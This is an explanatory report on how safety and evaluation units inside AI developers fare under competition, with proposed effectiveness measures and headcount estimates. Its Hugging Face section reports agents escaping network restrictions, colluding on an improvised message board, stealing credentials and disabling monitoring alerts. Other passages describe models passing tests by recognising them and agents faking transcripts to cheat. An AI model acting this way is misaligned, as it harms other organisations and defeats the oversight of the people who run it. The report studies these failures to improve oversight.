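# How safety teams and evaluation units fare when they grow inside competing AI developers

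## Safety units inside AI developers and the pressure of competition

Companies that train large AI models employ specialists to study how the models behave, test new models for dangerous abilities, and build safeguards (refusals, filters, monitoring and access limits) that reduce the harm a model can do. A safety unit is any group inside a developer whose main job is work of this kind. An evaluation unit is a safety unit that tests models and reports the results to the people who decide whether to release them.

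The companies that pay safety units earn their money by releasing the models those units test, and they have rivals who want to release something better first. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI developer Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that developers can change the size of the risk from AI. The risk depends on which safeguards they build, how they test them, and whether they will hold a model back when something looks wrong. Safety units do much of that work and advise on the rest, so it matters whether they keep their influence as their companies grow.

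### What the units do, from training to release

*Managing frontier AI risk*, an OpenAI post of November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal use and public release. During research, OpenAI is concerned about what the model may do on its own. Staff confine it to a sandbox, a closed computing environment with limited access to outside networks, while alignment researchers study whether it does what its developers intend. OpenAI tests the model's alignment before employees use it in their work, and monitors it closely once they do. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also has a section on review before internal deployment. With public release, OpenAI is also concerned about people who want the model's help with an attack.

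Evaluation units test whether a model has reached a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the developer's published safety framework requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model at the Critical level also needs them during development.

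Other staff build the safeguards and try to break them. Anthropic pays outsiders to find ways past its filters, and in February 2026 it set a goal of developing an internal method that would do at least as well as the hundreds of participants combined. In October the company declared the goal met in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, after comparing an automated system with the bounties it ran on its biological-weapons filters between April and September. Anthropic assessed its own result, but the case is relevant to discussions of headcount because a unit can do more testing without hiring anyone.

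Safety work continues after a model is released. In an update for the Paris AI summit, OpenAI (2025) described how platform safety teams write usage rules, monitor how people use the models, act against violations and share what they learn with teams working earlier in development.

While developing its model Astra in 2026, OpenAI introduced isolated test environments, restricted network access and extra monitoring. Internal tests then showed large advances in coding and hacking. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. The company paused any work on Astra that fell short of the new security rules and promised to ask government agencies and independent organisations to test the model before release. On 1 September, after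 further tests, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that the model was its first to reach that level. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

Within a few weeks, a test result changed how staff could handle the model and what safeguards its release required. But this is the company's own account, and it doesn't give the date when the product side had hoped to launch.

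### Who produces a finding, who receives it, who decides

The April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* describes how test results lead to a decision. Evaluators first run automated tests, each with a preset score indicating that the model may have crossed a capability threshold. They test a version that rarely refuses requests, because a determined attacker would try to get the most out of the model, and they treat the results as a lower bound on its capabilities. The results go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of leaders from across the company. The panel can conclude that the model has crossed the threshold, that it has not, or that it needs deeper study by outside experts or in a laboratory.

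When a model has crossed a threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report on the planned protections and the risk that would remain. The panel can then recommend release, ask for more tests, or propose different conditions. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists gradual release, restricted access and hosted access among the options that may suit different levels of risk.

The chief executive, or a person the chief executive names, makes the decision. The company's leadership also appoints the panel's members, for a year at a time, and can decide without them. The panel therefore advises but has no stop authority, meaning the recognised power to delay or halt a training run, an internal use or a release. The board can reverse a decision, and its Safety and Security Committee can demand reports. But company leadership briefs that committee on safety evaluations, as OpenAI explained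 when it made the committee independent, so the board may well hear of a finding from the people who have already decided what to do about it.

Anthropic's arrangement differs in how it handles justifications based on competitors' models. The company publishes Risk Reports with its reasons for going ahead. When those reasons rest partly on marginal risk, meaning the danger its model adds to what rivals' models already pose, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The Trust is an outside body that elects some of the directors.

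All these procedures start from a written report, but some findings are never written up. Between May and July 2026, OpenAI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) bypassed network restrictions during training and security tests and broke into systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) recounts from a UN panel's brief that engineers noticed some of the unauthorised traffic in May but understood what it meant only after an audit in July. In those two months, nobody had put together a warning that could be overruled.

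### Effectiveness, size, resources and independence

A safety unit is effective to the degree that it makes the developer act more safely than it would have without the unit. Many test reports are little evidence of effectiveness if the developer would have released every model on the same day with the same safeguards anyway. But those releases may not have needed any changes, which makes effectiveness hard to measure.

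Size is the number of people whose main job is the unit's work. Their most important resource is compute (the processing power that developers use to train, run and test models), but resources also include time with a model before release, access to versions that don't refuse requests, and money for outside experts. A unit is independent to the extent that the people whose work it judges can't influence its findings, its budget or its staff's careers. Much of that independence depends on the reporting line, the chain of managers who set the unit's budget, pay and promotions.

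In practice, a large safety unit may have too little compute to run its tests, and a well-equipped one may answer to the manager responsible for the launch date. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) describes one established way to protect independence, which is to have internal auditors report directly to the board. Under OpenAI's 2025 rules, by contrast, the executive who makes the release decision also chooses the advisers and funds the safeguards.

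### Three kinds of growth

The claim that a safety team has grown can mean quite different things, the simplest being that it has more staff. In November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved dozens of employees to security, safeguards and alignment, and that more than 100 others would follow, as Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d‘IA* reported. That is a large transfer, but an outsider cannot tell how much it changes without knowing how many people already worked in those areas or how big the company is.

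As a safety unit grows, the company around it grows too, giving the unit more work to check. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026) summarises a post by an anonymous OpenAI security engineer, who said that thousands of researchers build, alter and test the environments in which models train, which makes those environments harder to protect.

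The number of models and versions to test is also growing. OpenAI wrote in its 2025 framework that it could release better models more often because advances in reasoning required less training, and that it therefore needed automated tests that could keep up. New agents, and major changes such as letting customers retrain a model, can also require a fresh assessment. By September 2026 OpenAI was also arguing, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by trial and reward. That would move part of the workload from releases to training runs. Anthropic's spending gives a rough idea of the pace. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts its outlay on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared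 with $433 million in all of 2023. This spending doesn't measure the number of models, but a company that buys so much more compute is training and running far more than it used to.

A safety unit can grow while shrinking relative to its company and its workload. Suppose a unit of 30 people works in a company of 600 and tests four models a year. Later, the unit has 60 people, the company has 2,400, and there are 16 models a year to test. The unit has doubled in size, but its share of the staff has fallen from 5 per cent to 2.5 per cent, and it has half as many people for each model.

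### How competition weakens a unit, and how it can help

Competition puts the most direct pressure on the release date. Evaluators need a nearly finished model, so their work falls late in the schedule, and when a rival's launch brings the date forward, testing is the easiest stage to shorten. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman developed a formal model of an AI race in 2013. As a simple check on this pressure, Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that each developer publish how long it takes to build its systems and how long it takes to check them.

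Rivals can also hire away a unit's staff. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, points to ever larger pay packages across the industry, including one of more than $200 million that Meta used to hire an engineer from Apple. He was not a safety specialist, so the case shows how much companies will pay for scarce talent, but not how often safety units lose people this way.

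Safety work also competes with products for compute. The monitoring that OpenAI introduced in August 2026 adds about 20 per cent in compute overhead, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. But resources can also move towards safety, at least after a serious incident. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI said the same month it was giving more compute to the study of how its systems reason and act.

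Rewards inside the company also matter. If managers earn promotion by launching products, a bad test result threatens their careers and gives them reason to question the test or avoid ordering another. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that each decision be challenged by someone whose pay and promotion do not depend on its approval. California's lawsuit against OpenAI alleges an internal culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, though this is only one side's claim in a dispute.

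A rival's conduct can change the standard a safety unit applies. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a model at the High or Critical level without comparable protection. It must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change does not meaningfully add to the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. These conditions are meant to prevent a race to the bottom, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met them.

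AI developers have sometimes slowed down despite competition. OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026. It later said that this had weakened its competitive position and that it had acted without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards (InfoCom, *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη*, 2026). Anthropic delayed the initial training of new advanced models by six weeks. It also paused their general release at the end of November (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026). Both companies acted after months of embarrassing incidents, although Anthropic said that its delay was unrelated to them. These cases therefore do not show what a safety unit could have achieved without such incidents.

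Competition can also help a safety unit. A bank that lets an AI agent into its systems has good reason to ask how the developer tested it, and an insurer could charge less to a developer with good test results. Felstead accepts that developers could have a profit motive for safety if the market demands it or they fear costly regulation, but doubts that this motive would survive a fierce race. Recruits may also care about safety. In July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of AI companies signed a call for the tools to pace frontier development deliberately, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Signing a call is easier than turning down a job, so this is weak evidence that a good safety unit helps a company hire.

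Regulation has had a clearer effect. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice. A rule that binds every developer also removes the competitive disadvantage of being careful, and OpenAI's leaders now use this argument to support common standards. Voluntary schemes have less effect. In June 2026 the White House asked developers for access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release, but companies don't have to disclose whether they took part.

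A bolder argument is that a developer must win to make AI safe. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger thezvi discusses a critic's complaints about Anthropic, including the company's comment that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei answered the critic with a list of costly choices, including aggressive filtering of biological content and the delay of a model named Mythos. thezvi accepts that these were costly but thinks other considerations compelled several of them. The argument for winning holds only if the leader uses its lead to improve safety. Without some way to check that, a company could use the argument to justify almost any launch.

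### Why other industries come in

AI developers have too short a record to settle these questions. Anthropic (2026) dates the first version of its safety framework to September 2023, and OpenAI's followed that December. In the three years since, there have been few major releases per company and a good deal of reorganisation. Outsiders can't always tell what happened to a unit. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI disputes this.

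Developers also publish little about their internal organisation beyond the formal procedures. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave OpenAI 75 per cent for describing its governance structure, but 10 per cent for sharing information with other companies and governments. A description of the governance structure is useful, but it does not show a unit's budget or how often its advice changed a launch. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* found little evidence that internal or external assurance covers a developer's whole organisation, as most of it addresses narrow technical questions.

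Older industries have accident inquiries, court records and decades of data. Rosenbacke and colleagues compared fifty of their control mechanisms, from the football referee to the cord that lets any Toyota worker stop the line, and concluded that almost all began as a single rule applied at one point. OpenAI looks to aviation and nuclear power for its safety documentation, but concedes that it is harder to make equally rigorous arguments about AI because each new level of ability brings unexpected behaviour.

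A case from another industry is comparable if it meets three conditions. First, the firm has a market rival, because otherwise there is no competitive pressure to resist. Second, the harm is rare but severe, so years without an accident prove little and managers can easily mistake luck for safety. Third, the specialists work for the firm they judge, so the firm controls their careers.

Aircraft manufacturers and banks meet all three criteria fairly well. Spaceflight and naval submarine programs have rare disasters and in-house engineers, but the pressure there came mostly from schedules and budgets. Social media companies compete hard and employ their own safety staff, but many of the harms those staff handle occur daily, so they get far more feedback than an AI evaluator does. Drug reviewers work for the state and pollution auditors come from outside the plant, so neither field is evidence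 of how employees fare under their own managers. Drug regulation is still useful for studying how deadlines affect a reviewer's judgement, and pollution auditing for studying what happens when the company under inspection pays the inspector.

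## How to tell whether a safety unit is effective

Nobody can run the same company twice, once with a safety unit and once without, to see whether the unit makes a difference. Managers and outsiders therefore usually count the unit's staff, research papers and published test reports instead.

A large staff doesn't show that a safety unit is effective, because a developer can hire fifty evaluators and then give them the model two days before launch. A paper on detecting deception in AI models can be excellent and useful to the whole field even if the company that paid for it never applies the method to its own releases. Test reports are better evidence because they concern the company's own models, but a company normally publishes one after it has decided to release, and it chooses what to include. If the evaluators had asked for a delay and the chief executive had refused, the public report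 might look exactly the same.

These counts have some value, because a unit with no staff can't test anything, and a company that publishes nothing gives outsiders nothing to check. But a company can score well on all of them even if nobody listens to its safety unit.

### Rewarding what is easy to count

Weak measures do more damage once pay and promotion depend on them. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained why in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991). In the simplest version of their model, an employee divides effort between two tasks. The employer can't see the effort and can measure the results of only one task. The employee does some of the unmeasured work anyway, out of interest or conscience. If the employer then offers a strong reward for the measured task, the employee shifts effort to it, even when the unmeasured work is worth more. Holmström and Milgrom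 give the example of a teacher who spends less time encouraging curiosity and creative thinking when pay depends on pupils' test scores.

Evaluation units also do work that is hard to measure. A manager can count completed test runs and finished reports, but it is much harder to count an afternoon spent investigating an odd log entry that turned out to be harmless, or a conversation that persuaded a product manager to drop a risky feature.

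Let b₁ be the value to the company of an extra hour of measured work, and b₂ the value of an extra hour of unmeasured work. Let d be the unmeasured time an employee gives up for each extra hour that the reward draws into measured work. In simplified notation, the best reward is:

reward = (b₁ − d × b₂) / (1 + r × v × k)

In this formula, r is the employee's dislike of risk, v is the amount of luck in the measurement, and k is how quickly effort gets harder for the employee as they do more of it. These three only shrink the reward, while the top line determines whether there should be one at all. Suppose an hour of reporting is worth 1, an hour of investigation is worth 3, and each extra hour of reporting takes half an hour away from investigation. The top line is then 1 − 0.5 × 3 = −0.5. Each extra hour of reporting leaves the company worse off, so it should pay no bonus for reports.

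The argument fails when the two kinds of work help each other. If writing up routine tests makes people better investigators, d is negative and a reward for reports improves both. A manager can only guess at d, so the model is more useful as a warning than as a pay formula. It also gives managers a reason to separate the jobs. Some staff can run the standard tests and earn rewards for speed and coverage, while investigators receive a flat salary and are assessed by someone who understands their work.

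### Better measures and how to collect them

The most direct evidence that a safety unit is effective is a decision that changed because of its findings. To collect this evidence, the person responsible for a launch writes down the planned date, safeguards and access rules before testing begins. Someone outside both the product team and the safety unit later compares that plan with what the company did, and traces each difference to a finding or to some other cause. Without the earlier record, people will tend to remember that they always meant to add the safeguard. Similarly, nobody outside OpenAI can say how long the tests delayed Astra without a planned launch date. But product teams that expect tough questions will fix problems early, so a very influential unit may change few decisions just before launch. The comparison should therefore start with the first design.

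A company can measure how well a safety unit detects faults by planting some. Someone independent of the testers trains a model to misbehave on certain requests, switches off a filter, or inserts a false record of an agent contacting an outside machine. The detection rate is the share of planted faults that the unit finds. If a unit finds 14 out of 20, its rate is 70 per cent, but with so few trials the true rate could plausibly lie between about 46 and 88 per cent. Showing that a unit has improved from 70 to 80 per cent requires many planted faults. The rate also covers only the kinds of fault that somebody thought to plant.

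OpenAI has adopted part of this idea. Its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes adding tripwires and automated probes that regularly test whether its controls work. If OpenAI also records how often the controls miss a probe, it will have a detection rate. Detection rates matter more as units delegate reading to AI models. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), investigators from Redwood Research and METR, which evaluates AI models, used AI agents to go through more than a thousand very long transcripts. One agent missed a large amount of data while preparing a figure, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Hiding a few known items in the transcripts would have let them estimate how much the agents missed.

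Response time should be measured from the first record of a problem anywhere in the company, because measuring from when a senior manager hears of it leaves out the most important delay. Recognition, the decision and the shutdown should be timed separately, since delays at each stage have different remedies. If recognition is slow, the company needs better monitoring. A slow decision usually means that nobody knew who could make it. If staff decide quickly but the run continues for hours, they need better tools. The slowest cases are more informative than the average, since one slow response can be enough for a disaster. Staff can improve their times by dismissing alerts quickly, so someone should re-examine a sample of the alerts they closed.

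For every serious problem, the company should also record who noticed it first. If customers, independent researchers or victims keep finding problems before the staff do, internal detection is poor. But a company can raise the share of problems its staff find first by keeping outsiders away from its models, so that share means little unless we know how many outsiders were looking and what they could see.

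Finally, a safety unit should keep a log of the recommendations that management refused, recording who refused each one, why, and what would later show that the refusal was a mistake. The reasons are more useful than the number of refusals. Someone can check a а claim like "we tested this and the flaw is harmless" a year later, while "the launch can't wait" shows that the schedule takes priority when it conflicts with safety. A log with no refusals is ambiguous, because management may trust the unit or the unit may have learned to ask only for what it will get.

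### Estimating the flaws that nobody found

All these measures rely on problems that somebody has noticed. Two test teams can also estimate how many problems they have both missed if they examine the same version of a model separately. If the first team finds 30 problems, the second finds 24, and 18 appear on both lists, together they have found 30 + 24 − 18 = 36 different problems.

Of the first team's 30 flaws, the second team also found 18, or 60 per cent. If the second team finds 60 per cent of all flaws, then its 24 are 60 per cent of the total, which must be 24 / 0.6 = 40. In one step:

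estimated total = 30 × 24 / 18 = 40

About four flaws therefore remain unknown, but the numbers are so small that the true total of flaws could be as high as about 45. Ecologists use much the same method to estimate fish populations, by marking one catch, releasing it and counting the marked fish in the next.

The calculation assumes that the second team is no more likely to find a flaw that the first team found than one it missed. This assumption fails when the teams share methods. For example, a model might have 40 shallow flaws that the teams' usual methods can find and 20 deep ones that they can't. If the first team finds three quarters of the shallow flaws (30) and the second finds 60 per cent (24), they will have 18 in common on average. These are the same numbers as above, so the estimate is still 40, but the true total is 60.

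The same thing happens in a milder form when both teams find the same flaws easy to spot. Their lists then overlap more than they would by chance, and since the formula divides by the overlap, the estimate comes out too low. Two teams from one company, with the same training and software, should treat their result as a minimum. The estimate improves if the second team has different tools and a different background, and if neither team sees the other's list until both have finished. Dividing the work between the teams would make the estimate too high, because it reduces the overlap. With only 9 flaws in common, the formula gives 80, and the teams would be looking for flaws that may not exist.

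A model that recognises tests may behave well during them, which can hide unsafe behaviour from every team at once. Suppose that one model in ten is unsafe, that safe models always pass, and that an unsafe model passes 20 per cent of the time. After a clean result, the chance that the model is unsafe falls from 10 per cent to about 2 per cent. If an unsafe model instead recognises half of the tests and passes all of those, while still passing 20 per cent of the rest, its chance of passing rises to 60 per cent. A clean result then leaves about a 6 per cent chance that the model is unsafe.

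The agents that METR studied adapted to what they believed about a test. They wrongly believed that the scoring system would check their transcripts for cheating, and many researched ways to falsify the transcripts. METR found faked entries in roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated, all of them small experiments that were easy to spot. The agents were cheating on a test of hacking skill, not hiding from a safety test, but an evaluator can't assume that a model will ignore how it is evaluated.

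### The Hugging Face incident

That investigation concerned the attack of July 2026, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test of their hacking ability. According to METR, about 1,200 agents that should have had no contact with one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The attack is a good case for trying out the measures because the record of who saw what, and when, is unusually full. The table is based on OpenAI's technical report, except for the pause in testing, which is based on METR's account.

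| Date in 2026 | What people at OpenAI saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | OpenAI mentions no response |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged suspicious network activity, which responders traced to agents in a hacking test | On-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop |
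| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal software service | Staff took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and paused a number of tests |
| 7 July | Staff had fixed the weaknesses they knew of | OpenAI approved a restart |
| 17 July | Staff had learned that Hugging Face had suffered an attack | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
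| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual account activity inside OpenAI | Staff investigated |
| 20 July | Staff found stolen Hugging Face credentials and linked the two cases | OpenAI informed Hugging Face and shut down the hacking test |

Hugging Face noticed the attack first. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) of 16 July, it said that its own monitoring had flagged the intrusion earlier that week and that it had removed the attacker without knowing whose model was responsible. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI's staff asked for the stolen credentials to be revoked and learned that they already had been.

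OpenAI did find two related problems itself, the agents' control of its software service and their later intrusion into its wider infrastructure. It found the first only after the agents had caused an outage. An outsider was first to find the remaining problem, the only one of the three in which the victim was another company.

The response times were long. OpenAI recognised what had happened 55 days after the first observation in May and 23 days after the June alert. The agents first obtained internal data from Hugging Face's servers on the morning of 11 July, eight days before the alert that started OpenAI's investigation. Less than three hours after that alert, they read 956 stored secrets, and almost five hours after it, they created a new administrator account. Responders removed such accounts in the first hours of the next day, at least twelve hours after the alert.

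Rosenbacke and colleagues' account of the delay leaves out the decision of 27 June, when a warning did reach people who could have recommended a halt. They linked the activity to the message board and advised against stopping. Eight days later, on 5 July, responders found the compromised service, but the leaders responsible for detection and response still didn't know about the message board or see why the agents' communication mattered. The finding led OpenAI to pause tests and fix several weaknesses, but the people who approved the restart appear to have lacked a fact that their colleagues already knew. A log of refused recommendations would not have recorded this failure, because staff had advised continuing.

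Suspicious network activity would have looked fairly normal to the on-call staff, who were watching a test in which agents were supposed to hack things. Judging them fairly would also require knowing how many similar alerts they handled that month, and how many were harmless. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) highlighted OpenAI's concession that, with hindsight, some of the early signals could have led to an earlier response. The failure doesn't belong to the safety units alone, since security responders and researchers were also involved, and OpenAI doesn't name the team that made the observation in May.

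OpenAI has since set a goal of notifying security and research staff within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting worrying activity. If responders can't show within another 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. As worded, this policy would have led to a pause after a severe alert like the one on 27 June, because responders had confirmed that the activity was real. OpenAI also claims that its new monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but the company made the claim after studying this incident, and a system that catches a known case may still miss the next one. Planting unfamiliar kinds of faults would test the monitoring better.

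METR can confirm little of this, because the agreed scope covered how the agents behaved and excluded OpenAI's safeguards, investigation and planned repairs. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period under review as 7 to 13 July. METR puts the formal start at 26 June but adds that almost every transcript it read dated from 7 July or later. Several OpenAI researchers did tell the investigators that these models had tended to set up improvised message boards since at least May, which gives the early warnings some support, but METR doesn't record when the researchers had realised this. The public therefore depends almost entirely on OpenAI's own account of the decisions made in May and June.

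### What California alleges

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, challenged that account in court on 16 November 2026. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of ignoring or missing signs, in the weeks before the attack, that its agents had escaped and were misusing other companies' resources. It also alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies and continued testing despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak. No court has tested these claims. According to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the state wants a judge to order changes in how OpenAI works and make it give up any profits from the alleged practices.

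OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appears to single it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. Its spokesperson, quoted in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, said the company had worked extensively and transparently since July to understand and address misaligned behaviour (behaviour that departs from what the company intends). According to the Associated Press, OpenAI says this work includes technical and independent reports, stronger safeguards and a new framework for spotting such behaviour. The reply concerns the industry and the months after the attack, but the state's case rests largely on the weeks before it.

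The two sides also differ on how OpenAI found out. The state says that, by OpenAI's own claim, the company learned it had lost control only after Hugging Face informed it of the attack. According to the technical report, an internal alert on 19 July prompted the investigation, and OpenAI then approached Hugging Face. Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI noticed nothing until well after the threat was over and the FBI knew about it. Hugging Face detected the attack first in all of these versions, but whether OpenAI would have found out unaided matters for judging its monitoring.

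Bonta also alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times. This number is hard to interpret because a company that searches its records thoroughly will find more cases than one that doesn't. It would be more useful to know how many of these incidents OpenAI found itself, how quickly it responded, and how many others it missed. If OpenAI and an outside team searched the same records separately, they could use the overlap between their lists to estimate how many they had missed. The state says OpenAI has refused to provide detailed information about the incidents, while OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. If the case goes ahead, the court could order the company to produce internal records of who saw each warning and who decided how to respond.

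Response times calculated from a log of alerts also leave out any incident whose alert never arrived. According to the Associated Press, the state points out that OpenAI itself reported in October that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

### Grades from public documents

People outside a company rarely see its incident logs, so they often turn to published ratings. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a panel of seven AI researchers and governance experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. The institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, gathered the evidence from public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades without disclosing individual ones.

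Anthropic came first in the summer edition with a C+ (2.66 out of 4.3). OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, Meta a D+, and the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D−. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. In risk assessment, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all received a C+, but the institute put OpenAI ahead because of its broad set of tests and its varied work with external testers.

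The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026. About a week earlier, a team at OpenAI had seen agents reaching the internet without permission, and staff let the tests continue. The panel couldn't have known this, and OpenAI might have received the same grade if staff had stopped the tests that day. The grade may be a fair judgement of OpenAI's broad set of tests, but it isn't evidence of how staff respond when a test goes wrong.

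Grading from documents can still expose weak rules. The panel's recommendations to OpenAI included removing the leadership's power to override its Safety Advisory Group, and assessing the risks of internal use before rolling a model out across the company. The second recommendation addressed a risk close to the one that surfaced in July, though that attack arose during testing and not in everyday internal use. Documents are also good evidence of broken promises. The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if they approached a danger threshold.

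Companies that don't answer the survey are harder to grade. The panel found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, which didn't respond. xAI may well not have one, but an outsider can't tell whether a company lacks a team or just doesn't disclose it. Among the four companies that didn't respond, the best grade was a D−. The index usefully gives companies a reason to disclose more, but it also rewards work that is easy to see, so a developer could raise its grade by writing a better framework while its investigators fall behind. The survey already includes nine questions about safety practices, frameworks and teams. A few more, on response times, planted faults and refused recommendations, would make the grades better reflect what the units achieve, if someone outside the company could check the answers.

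## How many people a unit needs and what growth does to it

AI developers don't publish how many of their employees work on safety. Outsiders have estimated the number from staff profiles, research papers and job adverts. Estimates for the same company can differ more than tenfold, mostly because people disagree about what counts as safety work.

### Counts of safety staff

The Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson (2026) asked Glass.ai, a London business-intelligence firm, to estimate the number of safety staff at the leading developers after they declined to give her figures, as she reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*. The firm searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles for staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. It found 373 people working full time on safety among more than 11,000 employees, according to the full column in Mint, *Do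 AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* That is about 3.4 per cent.

Glass.ai used a generous definition that included people who secure AI tools or try to stop chatbots from harming users' mental health. It also counted temporary research fellows and participants in bug bounties (rewards for reporting flaws). But it could easily miss someone whose public profile doesn't describe their work, so the total may be too high or too low. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all said it was too low, but none offered another figure. Anthropic objected that safety was part of the work of all its key teams, and that the estimate of 119 people there left out many whose daily job is to reduce risks from advanced AI.

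The column doesn't divide the other 254 people among the remaining companies. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a short commentary on the column, mentions about 200 people at OpenAI and two or three at xAI, which would leave roughly 50 at Google DeepMind. But the commentary gives no source for these figures, and the subtraction isn't valid if they come from a different count.

A narrower definition gives much smaller numbers. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists 15 full-time technical safety researchers at OpenAI, 30 at Google DeepMind and about 600 in the whole field. Its estimates for the big companies are based partly on how much safety research those companies publish, so the estimates probably miss people who build filters or investigate misuse. OpenAI therefore had 15 safety staff or about 200, depending mostly on the definition. We would want a count that includes evaluators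 and people who build safeguards, but not general IT security, to judge whether a developer can test its models properly, and no public source has such a count.

Research output is a poor substitute for headcount. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* collected 59 posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind, and had an AI model judge from each title whether the work concerned safety, but titles don't show how many people did the work.

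Google DeepMind has disclosed how fast one of its teams grew but not how large it was, so a reader can't tell whether the team gained ten people or a hundred. Rohin Shah, Seb Farquhar and Anca Dragan wrote in *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* (2024) that their team had grown by 39 per cent the year before and by 37 per cent so far that year, or 90 per cent in total (1.39 × 1.37 = 1.90).

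The same caution applies to announcements of new teams. In October 2026 ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, set up a safety and alignment department in its AI research division, Seed. Tech Times UK's *TikTok Owner ByteDance Launches Global Hiring Drive for AI Safety Experts* (2026) reports that the company is recruiting 10 researchers in Beijing, Shanghai and San Jose, and promises them computing capacity comparable to that of the teams building its most advanced models. Lianhe Zaobao's *字节跳动设立AI安全与对齐部门 防范AI代理风险* adds that ByteDance is moving its existing Responsible AI team into the department, along with some of the staff who work on chat models. The department is therefore larger than the 10 vacancies suggest, but counting all of it as new would exaggerate how much ByteDance has added.

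Vacancies at other companies are also hard to interpret. In July 2026 Anthropic was hiring 32 specialists to prevent misuse of its models, according to the OECD's *Anthropic Hires AI Safety Experts to Prevent Catastrophic Misuse* (2026). If Anthropic filled every post and nobody left, Glass.ai's figure of 119 would rise by more than a quarter. In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (2026), written for the research institute Epoch AI, Denain and Hutcheson warned that one advert can lead to ten hires or none. They found that sales and related roles had risen within a year from 17 to 31 per cent of open positions at Anthropic and from 18 to 28 per cent at OpenAI. Research made up 12 per cent at Anthropic and 7 per cent at OpenAI. They didn't report safety as a separate category, so their data don't show whether safety units are keeping up with the companies'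 growth.

### Why workload is a better yardstick than share

Even an accurate figure for the share of employees who work on safety would be a weak guide to whether a unit is large enough. If a company with 200 safety staff grows from 4,500 employees to 8,000, their share falls from 4.4 to 2.5 per cent, and the company would need 356 safety staff to restore it. OpenAI plans to reach 8,000 employees by the end of 2026, close to double its size in March, according to the Intelligibberish blog post *Every AI Safety Researcher Could Fit on One Flight* (2026).

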